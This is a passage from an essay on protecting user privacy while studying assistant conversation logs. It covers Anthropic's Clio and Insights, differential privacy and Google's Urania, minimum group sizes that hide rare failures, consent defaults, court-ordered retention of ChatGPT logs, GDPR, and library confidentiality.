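By then Anthropic had renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and begun using it to run studies for outside researchers, who receive only the cluster descriptions and counts. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that the company gave the descriptions from these studies to privacy specialists at Imperial College London. In two weeks the specialists could not identify any user, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description contained the project's distinctive wording.

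The specialists worked from published results and did not plant conversations. Anthropic considers planting possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile. It announces a study's dates only afterwards, samples conversations at random and has staff review every description. Annamalai and colleagues respond that outside researchers, or people they know, might learn a study's design in advance.

Random sampling seems to me the strongest of these defences, but the attack's success rates don't account for it, because the patient's conversation was always in the sample. Each of Anthropic's outside studies used about 250,000 conversations. If users had 100 million conversations in the same period (an invented figure), each would have a 1 in 400 chance of being included. That makes it hard to target a particular person, though an attacker willing to expose anyone would have better odds.

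Anthropic acknowledges that readers can sometimes infer the small groups a report suppresses. If a report on a cluster of 100 conversations shows low frustration in 70% and medium frustration in 29%, the one remaining conversation must have had high frustration, even if the report omits that category. Anthropic counts such an inference as a privacy harm only if it helps reveal something about an identifiable person or group.

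### Differential privacy

Clio's safeguards depend on language models following their instructions. Differential privacy instead provides a mathematical guarantee that a published result barely depends on any one person's data. The usual method is to add random noise to each count before publishing it.

Suppose four people, including you, asked an assistant about a rare disease. Without you, the count would be three. Before publishing the count, the program adds random noise to it. The noise is zero with probability 1/3, plus or minus one with probability 1/6 each, plus or minus two with probability 1/12 each, and the probability keeps halving at each further step.

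| Published count | Probability if you asked | Probability if you did not |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 5 | 1/6 | 1/12 |

Whatever number appears, it is at most twice as likely in one case as in the other. Someone who thought beforehand that there was an even chance you had asked can become at most 67% sure. The general rule, for any set of possible results, is

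P(result with your data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without your data) + δ

and the same with the two cases exchanged. Here *ε* (epsilon) sets how much the probability may change. In the example e^ε is 2, so *ε* is about 0.69. The second quantity, *δ* (delta), is a small allowance for cases that break the limit, and is zero in the example. A smaller *ε* means more noise and more privacy. Noise of one or two hardly matters to a count of 4,000, but it makes a count of four nearly useless.

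According to *Differentially Private Search Log Sanitization*, Korolova and colleagues were the first to apply this idea to publishing search logs, in 2009. *Privacy in Search Logs*, from the same year, analysed methods for publishing frequent queries and found that the strict form, with *δ* at zero, leaves nothing useful. If only one person ever typed a certain query, a program that copies queries from the log could never publish it without that person's data, so under the strict rule it must never publish it with their data either. The same reasoning extends to queries typed by two people, then three, and so on. Both groups therefore used relaxed versions of the rule, which allow frequent queries to be published but still exclude rare ones.

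*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to conversations with assistants. The system, built at Google, groups conversations with a differentially private clustering method and adds noise to the size of each cluster. A language model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The system counts the keywords in each cluster, adds noise again, and passes only the most frequent ones to another model, which writes a description of the cluster. That model has no access to the conversations, so it has no private details to repeat.

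The researchers compared the results with those of a simplified Clio on the same conversations. (I added up the separate *ε* values for clustering, cluster sizes and keywords.)

| Setting | Total *ε* | Topics also found | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest privacy | 17 | 72% | about 3,700 |
| Strongest privacy | 5 | 8% | about 300 |

Without noise the figure was 91%, so most of the loss comes from the privacy guarantee. Even the strongest setting, with *ε* at 5, is loose compared with the example above, because it allows a result to become about 150 times more likely. That is a worst case, and real attackers usually achieve much less.

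AI judges preferred Urania's summaries to the ordinary ones in 62–70% of comparisons, but both kinds averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when a judge scored them separately. The comparisons also did not account for missing topics.

The fixed keyword list may hinder a search for unknown failures more than the noise does, because a need missing from the list can't appear in a description. One of Urania's methods builds the list from the conversations themselves, but it keeps only words that many conversations share.

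Urania also protects each conversation separately, so the users who retry most often get the least protection. If a user needs four conversations to work on the same problem, the guarantee for all four together weakens from an *ε* of 5 to 20.

In Annamalai and colleagues' tests, Urania resisted the attack much better than Clio, even with *ε* at 25. Between 15% and 51% of the attacker's confident answers were right, depending on the model, compared with 100% against Clio. Kairouz, one of the three researchers, also worked on Urania. Google has since applied Urania to users' requests for images in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026).

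### What a minimum group size hides

A rule that hides anything only a few people said will also hide failures that few people encountered. How much this matters depends on whether a need is rare in the whole log or only in the sample.

Anthropic doesn't publish its minimum group size. Suppose it is 50 people, the log holds 100 million conversations, and each person with a given need asks about it once:

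| People with the need | Expected in a sample of 250,000 | Sample needed to expect 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 250 | 50,000 |
| 3,000 | 7 or 8 | 1.7 million |
| 40 | 0.1 | none is large enough |

Spending more would solve the problem in the second row. Clio cost about $49 per 100,000 conversations in 2024, so a sample of 1.7 million would have cost around $800, a small expense for a company that wants to know why its assistant fails 3,000 people. Money would not solve the problem in the third row, because the rule is meant to hide groups of 40. If the assistant recommended a dangerous dose to all 40 people for the same rare disease, the rule would leave the error in place while protecting their privacy.

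Clio's clustering method puts every conversation into some group, so seven questions about a rare disease would probably land in a large cluster about medication, whose description would cover what most of its conversations had in common. Anthropic plans to substantially raise its minimums in future outside studies, which will make both problems worse.

A company could let a few trusted people look below the threshold, as Anthropic does for safety. This can find the 40 patients, but users must then rely on a promise about who will look instead of a limit on what anyone can learn. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that outside contractors review millions of conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. The case is at an early stage, but it suggests that some users don't trust contractors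 to read their conversations.

Anthropic (2026) found that badly worded questions put conversations into misleading categories, and that barring everyone from reading the conversations makes these errors hard to catch. This is a particular danger in a search for failures. If researchers ask Claude what went wrong in each conversation without letting it answer "nothing", it will name a fault every time, and the report will overstate how often things go wrong.

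A developer can sometimes test for a failure without keeping the user's original request. For example, if an authorised reader finds that the model gave a wrong dose, they can write a new request about the same disease with an invented patient and check whether the model still gets it wrong. If it does, the developer can save the invented request as a test and delete the original. This won't work when the failure depends on details that identify the user, as it might with a question about an unusual contract.

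Studying only users who consent avoids the need for secrecy. Anthropic asks participants in its AI-led interviews about sharing what they say, and may combine their answers with aggregated summaries of how they use Claude. But volunteers are a small, self-selected group, so a need that only 40 users have is unlikely to turn up among them.

With on-device analysis, the user's own phone or computer would look for failures and report only a noisy answer. Liu and colleagues suggest combining their guarantee with methods of this kind. In a simple version, each device answers the question "Did the assistant fail at this task?" truthfully three times in four and falsely otherwise, so no single answer shows for certain whether the assistant failed. With a million devices and no failures, about 250,000 would answer yes by chance, with a standard deviation of 433. If 100 users had met the failure,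 the expected number would rise by only 50. About 1,700 users would have to meet it to raise the expected number by two standard deviations.

This protects individuals well but is even worse at finding rare needs. The developer also has to know what to ask. If the model runs on the company's servers, the developer has the conversation anyway.

### What companies keep, and for whom

Users mostly agree to analysis by accepting a default. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that, unless consumers opted out, it would train models on their conversations and keep their data for five years, as Field reported in *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts*. It had previously trained only on conversations that users submitted as feedback. The company has since revised its privacy policy, most recently with effect from July 2026.

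Opting out of training may not stop a company from analysing conversations in aggregate. In its 2026 studies for outside researchers, Anthropic limited the Claude Code sample to people who let it use their data to improve its models, but mentions no such limit for ordinary Claude conversations. For its 2024 paper, Anthropic relied on a privacy policy that permits analysis of aggregated, anonymised interactions.

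Users can share more than they expect when they click a feedback button. In 2025 OpenAI warned on its help pages that if a user rated an answer, it might train on the whole conversation, even if the user had opted out of training. A tenant who gave a thumbs-down to one wrong paragraph about a lease could therefore also share everything they had written in that conversation about separating from a partner. Letting users send only the exchange they are complaining about would be fairer, although developers often need the earlier messages to diagnose the problem.

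Companies can't always keep their promises to delete conversations. In 2025, OpenAI normally erased a ChatGPT conversation within 30 days of the user deleting it. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company over the use of their articles, and wanted logs that might show ChatGPT reproducing them. On 13 May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete, including those that users had asked it to delete or privacy laws required it to delete (Wang 2025, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.13.25 Order ECF No. 551*). The duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, according to TechRound.

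The publishers then sought the logs themselves. OpenAI offered to search a sample of 20 million conversations for relevant ones, but Wang ordered it to hand over the whole sample with identifying details removed. In January 2026 a district judge upheld the order and rejected the company's argument about users' privacy, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. In March Wang ordered the production of another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

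The publishers later complained that OpenAI had redacted the 20 million conversations so heavily that they were unusable. They also alleged that it had held some 78 million de-identified conversations since before the lawsuit, according to a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*. Whoever is right, the dispute shows the same conflict as Urania's missing topics, because removing what could identify people can remove what the reader needs. On 2 November 2026 the parties were still awaiting a ruling on the main claims, according to Rijo (2026), *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

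Under the purpose limitation principle in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not later use it in ways incompatible with those purposes. Suppose a tenant describes a separation to get advice about a lease. Checking whether the advice was good is fairly close to that purpose, and training a new model on the conversation is further from it. To judge whether a new use is compatible, the company has to consider the link between the purposes, the sensitivity of the data and what the user could reasonably expect, unless the user has consented or another law allows the use.

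The regulation does not apply to anonymous data, so whether it covers cluster descriptions depends on whether they count as anonymous. Anthropic assesses its releases using draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which set out three tests: whether anyone could single out a person in the data, link the data to other records about that person, or infer something specific about them. Even if a description passes all three, the regulation still covers the company's processing of personal conversations to produce it.

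### The library's way

Libraries follow a stricter norm. The American Library Association's code of ethics commits librarians to keeping confidential what people seek, borrow and consult. Many libraries' systems delete the link between a borrower and a book once the book is returned, so those libraries no longer have that record to give to a reporter or a court.

This limits what libraries can learn, and it is one reason researchers had to send in testers with prepared questions or stand at the catalogue asking people what they wanted. But some gaps can be found without knowing who ran into them. Graham could add a cross-reference for "assisted human reproduction" from the failed query alone, without knowing who had typed it or whether anyone else ever had.

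An assistant's developer could do the same with failures that make sense from a single message, by storing that message without the account or the rest of the conversation. The tenant's first question would be safe to keep this way, but the later messages, which explain why the first answer was wrong, would identify the tenant.
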